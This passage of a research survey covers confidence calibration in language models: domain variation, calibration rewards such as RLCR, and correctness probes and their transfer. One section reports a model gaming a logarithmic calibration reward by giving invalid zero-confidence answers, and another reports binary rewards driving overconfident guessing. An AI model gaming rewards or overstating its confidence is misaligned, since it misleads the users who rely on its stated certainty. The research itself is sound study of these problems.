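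Comparing confidence signals by calibration error alone can also hide differences between them. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers and an internal signal had pooled calibration errors of 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, differences small enough to be chance. But agreement among answers scored more than twice as high as stated confidence on the part of the Brier score that measures how well a signal separates better answers from worse ones.

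### Separating self-knowledge from skill

A model's AUROC can improve without the model getting better at judging its answers. Cacioli found that AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with confidence of at least 70. On those it still got wrong, its confidence was less than three points lower than the older model's. Most of the gain came from making fewer confident errors. Claude Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1 in a different way. It fixed only 35% of such errors, but average confidence on the rest fell from 89 to 81.

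Researchers usually correct for skill with the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, as Servajean and Servajean did. The ratio requires a decision between two options, which their classification tasks had but trivia lacks, because the model can answer with any name or date. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that if a researcher uses "right" and "wrong" as the two options anyway, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness. Their ratio then stays close to 1 however well or badly the model judges its answers. An early version of that paper made this mistake.

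Later versions use a measure from information theory instead:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone looks at the confidence, and the numerator is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. The first worked example had ten answers, with confidence of 0.9 on six (five right) and 0.7 on four (two right). The uncertainty is 0.88 bits without the confidence and 0.79 bits with it, so the confidence removes about 10% of the uncertainty.

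Cacioli applied the measure to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 5,000 trivia questions and treating the average token probability of each answer as the model's confidence. The study has since needed a second correction because the software that marked the answers often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. For one model, it had missed 53% of the answers that people judged correct. After the fix, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four to the third most informative. An earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence no longer held.

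The difference between subjects remained with the new marking software. Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models. For Gemma-2, it removed 28% of the uncertainty on popular culture but only 8% on science and technology. The software still makes mistakes. About 18% of the answers it rejects are right, and this rate varies between models. This is a bigger problem for comparing models than for comparing subjects within one model, unless the software also makes more mistakes in some subjects than in others.

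In two studies, confidence was a poor guide to which science answers were correct. One study used small models' token probabilities on open-ended trivia, and the other used larger models' stated confidence on a multiple-choice exam. Because the studies differ in so many other ways, their agreement is better evidence of a real difficulty with science than either result alone.

### Over- and underconfidence from task to task

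The evidence on formal reasoning is less consistent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through trivia, mathematics and logic puzzles step by step, then asked them for the probability that each finished answer was right.

| Model | Subject | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.315 | 0.330 | 0.751 |
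| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.286 | 0.313 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.077 | 0.114 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.108 | 0.140 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.472 | 0.456 | 0.695 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error was six times as high on logic as on trivia, although its AUROC was almost the same in both subjects. GPT-5.4 had both its worst calibration and its best discrimination in mathematics.

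In Cacioli's exam study, GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of only 0.539 on formal reasoning. The questions were different, and that study did not ask the models to reason before answering. A model that has written out its working may have more information for judging its answer, so poor discrimination in formal subjects may partly reflect how the test was run.

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, whose confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79% over all the question sets. The models tended to be overconfident on logic questions from the US law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, and underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions. A user who had seen only the SAT results would have concluded that the models were underconfident, which was wrong for the logic questions.

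Some models err in the same direction on every type of question tested, while others vary. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 50 private questions of each of four types: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of exact words from books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of one kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations, which is further evidence against a general weakness in formal subjects.

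On the unknowable questions, the better models usually gave a confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but they were right considerably more often than that. The 25% seems to have stood for "I don't know" rather than for an estimate of their success. The same figure could mean something different on another type of question.

A pooled average can hide differences in calibration between datasets. In *Zuse*, Imam (2026) trained three "decision models", which return a probability for each of a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Imam fitted one temperature to each model and tested them on 11 datasets in 27 European languages. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, had a calibration error of 0.016 when the results were pooled, but 0.035 when the error was calculated within each dataset and then averaged. The pooled figure was lower because errors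 in opposite directions cancelled out.

The gap between the model's average confidence and its accuracy ranged from −0.071 to +0.091. All three models were overconfident on knowledge quizzes and underconfident when judging whether sentences in Nordic languages were grammatical. The best temperature for each dataset ranged from about 0.25, which makes confidence more extreme, to 2.5, which makes it more moderate, so no single setting could suit them all. The one Imam fitted reduced the error on only seven of the 11 datasets.

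Changing the language mattered much less. On the same reading and topic questions in 26 languages, the confidence gap had a standard deviation of 0.015 across languages, and chance alone would produce about 0.014. Kale also found that calibration stayed much the same when questions were translated from English into Marathi, an Indian language. But it became much worse on 201 new questions about local events, which native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports. Translation keeps the subject matter the same, and in Kale's tests the change in subject matter made the difference.

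Imam sells Zuse, trained most versions only once, and used the same datasets to choose between them. This probably makes the headline accuracy and pooled error look better than they would on fresh data. It seems less likely to explain the opposite errors on grammar and general knowledge, which appeared in models of three sizes.

### The newest models

For the newest frontier models, the closest available figures measure whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. That implies it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, or more than half of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4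 Carbon gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right.

A low rate of wrong answers doesn't prove good self-knowledge, because a model can achieve it by often declining to answer. The small model LFM3-1.7B had a wrong-answer rate of 8%. Artificial Analysis shows the results by subject as colours, scaled separately within each subject, and the results combine knowledge with willingness to abstain. Readers therefore can't use them to tell whether Fable 5.2 recognises its mistakes better in law than in health. A year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that no model led in all six areas.

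How often a model abstains can also change from one release to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. What a user has learned about when Mythos 5 abstains is therefore slightly out of date for Mythos 5.1.

### One ability or many

There is some evidence that models have a single general ability to judge their answers, which would mean that those that do it well in one subject do it well in the others. In Cacioli's exam study, Claude Opus 4.6 was above the average of the 33 models in all six subject groups, and Gemma 3 12B was below it in all six. The correlation between subjects was weak, at 0.173, but small numbers of errors add noise, which would make a real connection look weaker. When Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia alone, its predictions were better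 than chance on every other task they tried.

The evidence that a model's self-knowledge differs by subject is weaker than individual results suggest, because its pattern of strong and weak subjects hardly repeats from one half of an exam to the other. The clearest subject differences, such as the difficulty with science, appear across many models, so they may come more from the kind of question than from gaps in a particular model's self-knowledge.

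Research on human metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking, suggests that some confidence signals in the brain are specific to one domain and others are shared across domains, according to *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025).

The language-model results also fit best with a mixture of general and subject-specific parts, with the general part mostly in discrimination and the subject-specific part mostly in calibration. If a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in one subject, it will probably do so better than chance in the next, as long as the method of asking stays the same. The model's percentages are much less likely to stay accurate, and it can switch between overconfidence and underconfidence.

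## Whether training a model to state its confidence carries over

Training a model to state its confidence as an accurate percentage on one set of questions might also make its percentages more accurate on others. Researchers have tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's better answers, and with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs.

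### Why rewarding right answers encourages guessing

Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly. Guessing earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favours the guess. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it gives the model no incentive to match that confidence to its accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained this way stated 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset they tried.

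Their alternative is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. If an answer has a true probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

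$$E[R] = p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The term (*q* − *p*)² reduces the reward unless the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the true probability that the answer is right, so the best *q* is *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60% and 0.27 if it states 90%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

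Some other calibration rewards can favor deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an honest attempt at a hard question can receive a negative reward. Damani and colleagues showed this with a game in which the model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which resulted in perfect calibration and zero accuracy. The RLCR model was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The logarithmic version did not collapse this way on ordinary questions.

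The proof covers only the questions used in training. A model could earn the highest possible reward on them and still state any confidence level in another domain, because its answers there don't affect the reward. The proof also describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach.

### RLCR outside its training domain

Damani and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both from some questions to make the answers much less certain. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed what might be wrong and then stated its confidence. The researchers tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

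| Training | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other datasets: ECE | Six other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with RLCR on HotpotQA also improved calibration on the six other datasets, where it cut calibration error to about half the base model's. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, with an error more than twice RLCR's. RLCR's accuracy on these datasets was 56.2%, slightly higher than that of the base model or ordinary reinforcement learning.

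But the error was also seven times as large as on HotpotQA. Someone who had checked the model only there would expect its percentages to be off by about 3 points, and they were off by 21. AUROC hardly changed, at 0.69 and 0.68, so the model's confidence ranked its answers about as well as it had on HotpotQA.

The size of the loss depends on the dataset. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, quote RLCR's results on two sets of factual questions. On TriviaQA, the calibration error was only 0.06, with accuracy of 60.8%, close to the 62.1% on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure facts, the error was 0.34, with accuracy of 12.1%. A dataset can also make a bad method look good. All the methods answered about 90% of CommonsenseQA correctly, so the model that always stated 85% to 100% confidence appeared well calibrated there.

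Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on the other datasets from 0.46 to 0.39, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.26 even without writing the analysis.

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models. OLMo-2-7B had a calibration error of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.20 elsewhere, much like the original. Qwen3-8B had an error of 0.23 on HotpotQA and 0.17 elsewhere, so its calibration was better outside the training domain. The sevenfold loss came from one model, and a good estimate for another model would require a new test.

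Training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics gave a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on five other datasets. Training it first on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis lowered the error on the other datasets to 0.18, but also lowered accuracy there from 50.9% to 43.8%. This version often worked out the right answer to a non-mathematical question and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8% and calibration error to 0.21. Choosing by calibration error alone would therefore have favored the least accurate version.

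### When the reward doesn't change the number

Xi and colleagues tried an RLCR-style reward on Qwen3-14B, using trivia questions. In their longest run (437 training steps), average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy moved between 69% and 81%. None of their other configurations changed the stated confidence either. They had tuned these runs only lightly, so the results don't rule out the method working on this model.

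One possible reason is how the training compares outputs. The usual algorithm samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. If every sample has a confidence of about 0.92, the group contains no better number to reinforce. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in their own training, where confidence collapsed to a few values early on and never recovered.

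Fine-tuning the model before RLCR may help. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds this step to spread out the model's stated confidence values. With Qwen3-8B, this reduced calibration error on eight benchmarks from the training domain and eight from outside it.

### Three later methods

Several groups have since tried to improve on RLCR, and each retrained it as a baseline. They used different models, training data and test questions, so the fairest comparison is between each method and the RLCR model from the same study.

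Finlay and colleagues' method, released in June 2026, has the model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the question, and the reward compares this estimate with the share of its sampled attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is right, and the reward compares that estimate with whether the answer is correct. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion- and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics and evaluated the second estimate.

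In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (September 2026) took confidence out of the model's text. Their method, companion calibration, trains the main model on right answers alone. A small separate network reads the main model's internal activations during the same training and learns to predict which answers are right.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, November 2026) changed what the reward measures. The method pools answers to many questions and sorts them by confidence. For each of several tolerated error rates, it finds the cut-off that accepts the most answers without exceeding that rate. The reward for a right answer increases the further its confidence is above the cut-off, and the reward for a wrong answer increases the further its confidence is below it. If the cut-off is 0.5, a right answer gets a reward of 0.04 at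 confidence 0.7 and −0.04 at confidence 0.3. The paper measured coverage at 5% risk, the largest share of answers a user could accept with at most 5% of them wrong.

| Method and model | Trained on | Tested on | Measure | RLCR | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIBER, 7B | Mathematics | Science (GPQA) | ECE | 0.149 | 0.093 |
| CALIBER, 7B | Mathematics | TriviaQA | ECE | 0.161 | 0.082 |
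| CALIBER, 7B | Mathematics | SimpleQA | ECE | 0.546 | 0.296 |
| CALIBER, 30B | Mathematics | Science (GPQA) | ECE | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| CALIBER, 30B | Mathematics | TriviaQA | ECE | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| CALIBER, 30B | Mathematics | SimpleQA | ECE | 0.437 | 0.399 |
| Companion, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Five factual datasets | ECE | 0.354 | 0.104 |
| Cross-question, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Coverage at 5% risk | 12.3% | 23.6% |
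| Cross-question, Gemma 4 E2B | HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Coverage at 5% risk | 7.8% | 5.0% |

CALIBER had a lower calibration error than RLCR in all six comparisons, but it still did badly on SimpleQA. The models got about 5% of those questions right, after training on a subject where they got about 80% right, and their calibration errors of 0.296 and 0.399 came almost entirely from overconfidence. CALIBER's advantage was also mostly in how closely the stated percentages matched accuracy, and less in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. On the science questions, the 7B model's AUROC was 0.585 with CALIBER, slightly below the 0.601 with RLCR.

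In-domain results did not reliably predict which method would carry over. Finlay and colleagues trained a version with the two targets swapped, scoring the number stated before reasoning against a single answer and the number stated afterwards against the success rate. For the 7B model, the swapped version had a slightly lower error on mathematics, 0.024 against 0.028, but a higher error on all three other datasets, including 0.529 against 0.296 on SimpleQA. The 30B model trained with a simplified version of another method had an error of only 0.023 on mathematics but 0.756 on SimpleQA. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.508, so it was probably giving nearly every answer there the same confidence.

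Companion calibration reports a similar result. The companion network and RLCR had almost identical errors on mathematics, 0.103 and 0.105, but on factual questions RLCR's error more than tripled while the companion's was 0.104. Ni and colleagues' RLCR model also got only 53.9% of the mathematics right, compared with 63.8% for the model trained for accuracy alone, a drop that Damani and colleagues had not found. However, the companion's number never appears in the model's text, so the model's own stated confidence is no better than before. Like a probe, the companion also needs access to the model's internals.

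The coverage figures show how well confidence ranks answers in a new domain, but not whether a user could find the right cut-off there, because Rodriguez and Rohrbach set it using the correct answers to the test questions. Even with this help, a user of the better Qwen model could accept fewer than a quarter of its answers outside HotpotQA, compared with 74.7% on HotpotQA. The result for Gemma, a smaller model on which RLCR did better, suggests that the advantage also depends on the model.

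### Fine-tuning on examples of confidence

Researchers fine-tuned models to state their confidence before these rewards existed. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a confidence for its answers, using its observed accuracy as the target. According to Xi and colleagues, Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that probes on a frozen model generalised poorly, and they trained a separate model to predict correctness.

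In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth tested whether fine-tuned confidence carries over to new subjects and to a new kind of judgement. For each question, they measured how much the model's sampled answers agreed, looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that rate as its confidence. The training questions came from academic exams, school mathematics and trivia. On new questions from the same sources, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 0.42–0.75 to 0.04–0.08.

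They also trained models on a second task, in which the model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's results for stated confidence in three domains that were not in the training data.

| New domain | ECE: before | ECE: confidence training | ECE: both tasks | AUROC: before | AUROC: confidence training | AUROC: both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
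| Common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Discrimination improved in every new domain. Calibration improved in medicine and law but worsened on common misconceptions, where the untrained model had been fairly well calibrated. Calibration error in medicine and law was still several times as large as on the training subjects.

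Training a model to state its confidence accurately as a percentage did not reliably make it better at picking the easier of two questions, and training it to pick the easier question did not reliably improve its stated percentages. This limits the use of a model with well-calibrated answers for deciding which questions to send to a person. Training on both tasks further improved stated confidence in the new domains, but it made Llama-3.1-70B slightly worse at choosing between questions than training on choosing alone.

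After reinforcement learning failed, Xi and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. Their method, self-distillation, uses a probe to score the model's answers to trivia questions. The researchers replace the confidence stated in each answer with the probe's score, then fine-tune the base version of the model on the edited text, so the finished model works without the probe. For Qwen3-14B, calibration error fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on three other sets of factual questions.

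When Xi and colleagues trained the model to state its observed accuracy on each question instead of the probe's score, the error on the other question sets was 0.227. This higher error is surprising because observed accuracy was the better estimate of how often the model would get a training question right. They suggest that the probe's score reflects information already in the model's activations, which the model can learn to report on any question. Some of the variation in observed accuracy isn't reflected in the activations, so the model can only memorise it question by question. Most of the probe's advantage came from questions that the model almost never got right.

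Self-distillation did not remove confident misconceptions. In a multiple-choice version of the test, the researchers asked each question with the options in four different orders. On questions where the trained model chose the same wrong answer in every order, its stated confidence averaged 69%. The three other factual sets also resemble the training questions in format. On mathematics the trained model ranked its answers well, but it got 90% of them right, so the test could reveal little overconfidence. Xi and colleagues claim calibration only for factual questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports inconsistent gains when probes move between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

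### More training domains and larger models

Training a model on several domains at once seems to do little harm to its calibration in each. GPT-4.1-mini was about as well calibrated on each of the three training subjects when trained on all three as when trained on one alone. It is less certain whether the variety helps in a fourth domain. When Steyvers and colleagues trained models on one subject to choose between two questions, the models improved little or not at all on the other subjects, and sometimes got worse. Training on all three subjects improved their choices in new domains overall. However, these comparisons used different test questions, and they involved choices between questions rather than confidence stated as a percentage.

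Kadavath and colleagues found earlier that adding three tasks to trivia in training improved predictions on school mathematics, although those predictions went from too low to too high. This also suggests that more varied training helps. Damani and colleagues expect more varied training data to make RLCR more robust, but they didn't test this. Wald and colleagues' theory requires more than twice as many training domains as misleading features, and a language model could pick up far more such features than three or four domains can rule out.

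None of these results comes from training a frontier model. The largest model of known size is Llama-3.1-70B, and most of the others have between 2 and 30 billion parameters. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.1-mini, but it was the smaller version of a 2025 model. In the CALIBER study, the 30B model trained with RLCR had somewhat lower errors outside mathematics than the 7B model, but the two also differ in design, so size may not be the reason.

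In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to say whether they knew the answers to trivia questions. They then measured how well the replies separated questions the models got right from those they got wrong, with 0 meaning chance. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above two large models they had not trained, GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95). Such training can therefore help small models a great deal, but the comparison doesn't show how much a large model would gain, or whether its stated percentages would be accurate in a new domain. Developers of frontier models may already use similar rewards in training, but the nine releases that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed included no calibration results that would show whether they do.

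## Whether internal signs of a right answer carry over

A model's activations can contain information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compared probes that read these activations with stated confidence in five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. After the model had answered, the probes had a calibration error 0.17 lower than stated confidence on factual questions, 0.18 lower on logic and 0.06 lower on mathematics. But each probe had trained on answers from the dataset it was tested on. A probe would be far more useful if it worked on subjects where nobody had checked any answers.

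### How a probe is trained

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, follow the usual steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions, and a second language model marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.
2. The researchers record the activations at one layer, at the token that ends the answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B this is a list *h* of 3,584 numbers.
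3. They give each answer a score, *s = θᵀh + b*, where *θ* holds one weight for each number and *b* is a constant. They choose *θ* and *b* to minimise

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln\bigl(1+\exp(-y_i s_i)\bigr)$$

where *y_i* is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first term keeps the weights small, which discourages memorising. The second is an average over the *N* answers, and it is large when many scores have the wrong sign.

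4. For a new answer, they compute the score *s* and convert it to a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%.

The weights of a logistic regression probe define a direction in the space of a model's activations, and the probe gives higher confidence to answers further along that direction. Several researchers have proposed that one such direction marks correctness in every domain. If they are right, a developer could train a probe on trivia, where answers are easy to check, and use it on questions about drug doses.

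Even a direction that worked in every domain would guarantee only that the probe ranks answers usefully. The probe's percentages also depend on *b* and the size of the weights, both of which come from the source domain.

### Seven datasets, seven probes

Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven datasets and tested each probe on all seven. Natural Questions and SimpleQA contain general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD test reading comprehension on general topics, BioASQ covers biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K contain arithmetic word problems. The main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B, and results were similar for two other small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

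Probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions. The biology and arithmetic probes did not fit this pattern, and AUROC fell a lot in most other transfers between datasets.

The researchers then compared the probes' directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine was above 0.7 between TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs. The more similar two directions were, the better the probes transferred. The correlation was 0.59, so similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost. Azizian and colleagues say the differences in direction caused the losses, but a correlation can't establish that.

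Training on more varied data didn't solve the problem. For each dataset, a probe trained on the other six did substantially worse than the dataset's own probe. The best weighted sum of the six other probes' directions also did worse, even though the weights were chosen using labelled answers from the target dataset, so the target's direction was not simply a combination of the others. A larger system, with 16 small neural networks and a gate that chose among them, did no better than a plain probe trained on the same six datasets.

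When these signs fail to carry over to another task, one likely reason is that the activations cluster by task. Activations for a biology answer and an arithmetic answer differ much more than those for a right and a wrong answer in either subject.

Using a stricter cut-off to keep out wrong answers also excluded most of the right ones. The researchers wanted to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers in an unseen dataset. Their most cautious method accepted only 9% on average, but it also accepted only 24% of the right answers.

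Orgad and colleagues had reached a similar result with ten datasets and four models in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). Their error detectors transferred only between tasks that required similar skills, and the team concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also reports nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks.

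### Judging a statement and judging an answer

Much of the evidence for a universal direction comes from a different kind of probe. The model reads a statement a researcher wrote, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the probe predicts whether it is true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) distinguishes this "input-truth" from "output-truth", the correctness of what the model itself wrote.

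False statements in a model's input may be easier to detect from its activations than errors in its own answers. If a researcher writes that Paris is in Australia, the model has almost certainly learned otherwise. But when a model answers a question wrongly, it has usually produced the answer that its training made most likely, so its activations may contain no sign that the answer is false. A probe that catches planted falsehoods could therefore miss the model's own mistakes, which are the ones that matter to someone relying on its answers.

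Some probes transfer well between sets of given statements. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on statements about Spanish-English translations. The probes were right 97% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording alone could explain this and found that a classifier given only the words was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements, for a model with 13 billion parameters, got just 7% of "smaller than" statements right, because the pattern it had learned reversed with the wording.

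Larger models seem to have more consistent truth directions. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions across six topics. The probes scored above chance (an AUROC above 0.5) on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Because that threshold is low, the trend is more informative than the counts.

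Bao and colleagues also took a probe trained on statements and applied it to answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written itself, which is a more direct test of the hypothesis. The model got 55.3% of its sampled TriviaQA answers right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. It therefore accepted 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so the signal carried over from statements to answers but didn't screen out most of the errors.

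### One shared direction or many

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and domain-specific truth directions, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or ethically. Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others, but were close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to transfer, there may still be a general direction that its training data didn't reveal.

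They also question the use of ordinary cosines to compare probes. Activations hardly vary along most of the thousands of dimensions, so differences there can make two probes look unrelated even if they would rank answers in much the same way. A version of the cosine that gives these dimensions little weight explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Low cosines like those that Azizian and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence that the directions have nothing in common. However, the improved measure cannot predict transfer to an unchecked domain, because it requires a probe already trained there.

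The two groups' findings are closer than their titles suggest. Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all seven datasets, and it was only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. In both studies, a single direction worked on every domain whose answers were used in training. A hospital with no checked answers to train on needs a probe that works on a domain left out of training. In the tests on models' own answers, training on six other datasets did not produce one.

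Training probes on more datasets may help them transfer. According to Poulis and colleagues, a 2024 study found that probes trained on a single task failed on others but transferred better after training on more than 40 varied datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), joint training on several datasets improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models tested. For Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and a small Llama model, AUROC on two sets of science and common-sense questions rose by 0.23 to 0.42.

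In the same study, a probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an AUROC between 0.18 and 0.47 on the HaluEval dataset, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A probe retrained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the first probe failed even though the model's internal signals contained the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Harder questions on the same subject

Poulis and colleagues kept the subject the same and added steps. Their simplest statements place one city in a country. Others negate such a statement, join two of them with "and", or give the number of listed cities in a certain country. They did the same for arithmetic, with one, two or three operations. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and mainly report results for Llama-3.1-8B.

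A probe trained on the simplest city statements worked on negated and joined ones but not on counting over longer lists. Training on a harder task, lists of two cities, didn't solve this. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the model's activations did contain information about the longer lists, but along a different direction. In arithmetic, even a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the drop.

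A probe that detects whether a model has correctly identified a drug as an antibiotic might fail when the model has to calculate a dose from a child's weight. Both tasks are about medicine, but the second takes several steps.

Whether a probe transfers also depends on the layer and the prompt. In some early layers, probes trained on plain city statements got the negated ones almost exactly backwards, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers. Adding "Is the following correct?" to the prompt made the directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to the originals and improved some transfers from arithmetic to facts. A failed transfer at one layer with one prompt therefore doesn't prove that every probe would fail, although Azizian and colleagues got similar results at two layers and two token positions.

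### Removing shortcuts from the training data

A probe can predict correctness from an incidental feature such as answer length, if long answers are wrong more often in the training set. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, designed training data that rule this out. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the length of an answer nor the word alone could help the probe.

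Small neural networks were trained only on TriviaQA and compared with networks trained in the ordinary way on right and wrong answers. The table gives AUROC.

| Model | Training data | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Added word | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Added word | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
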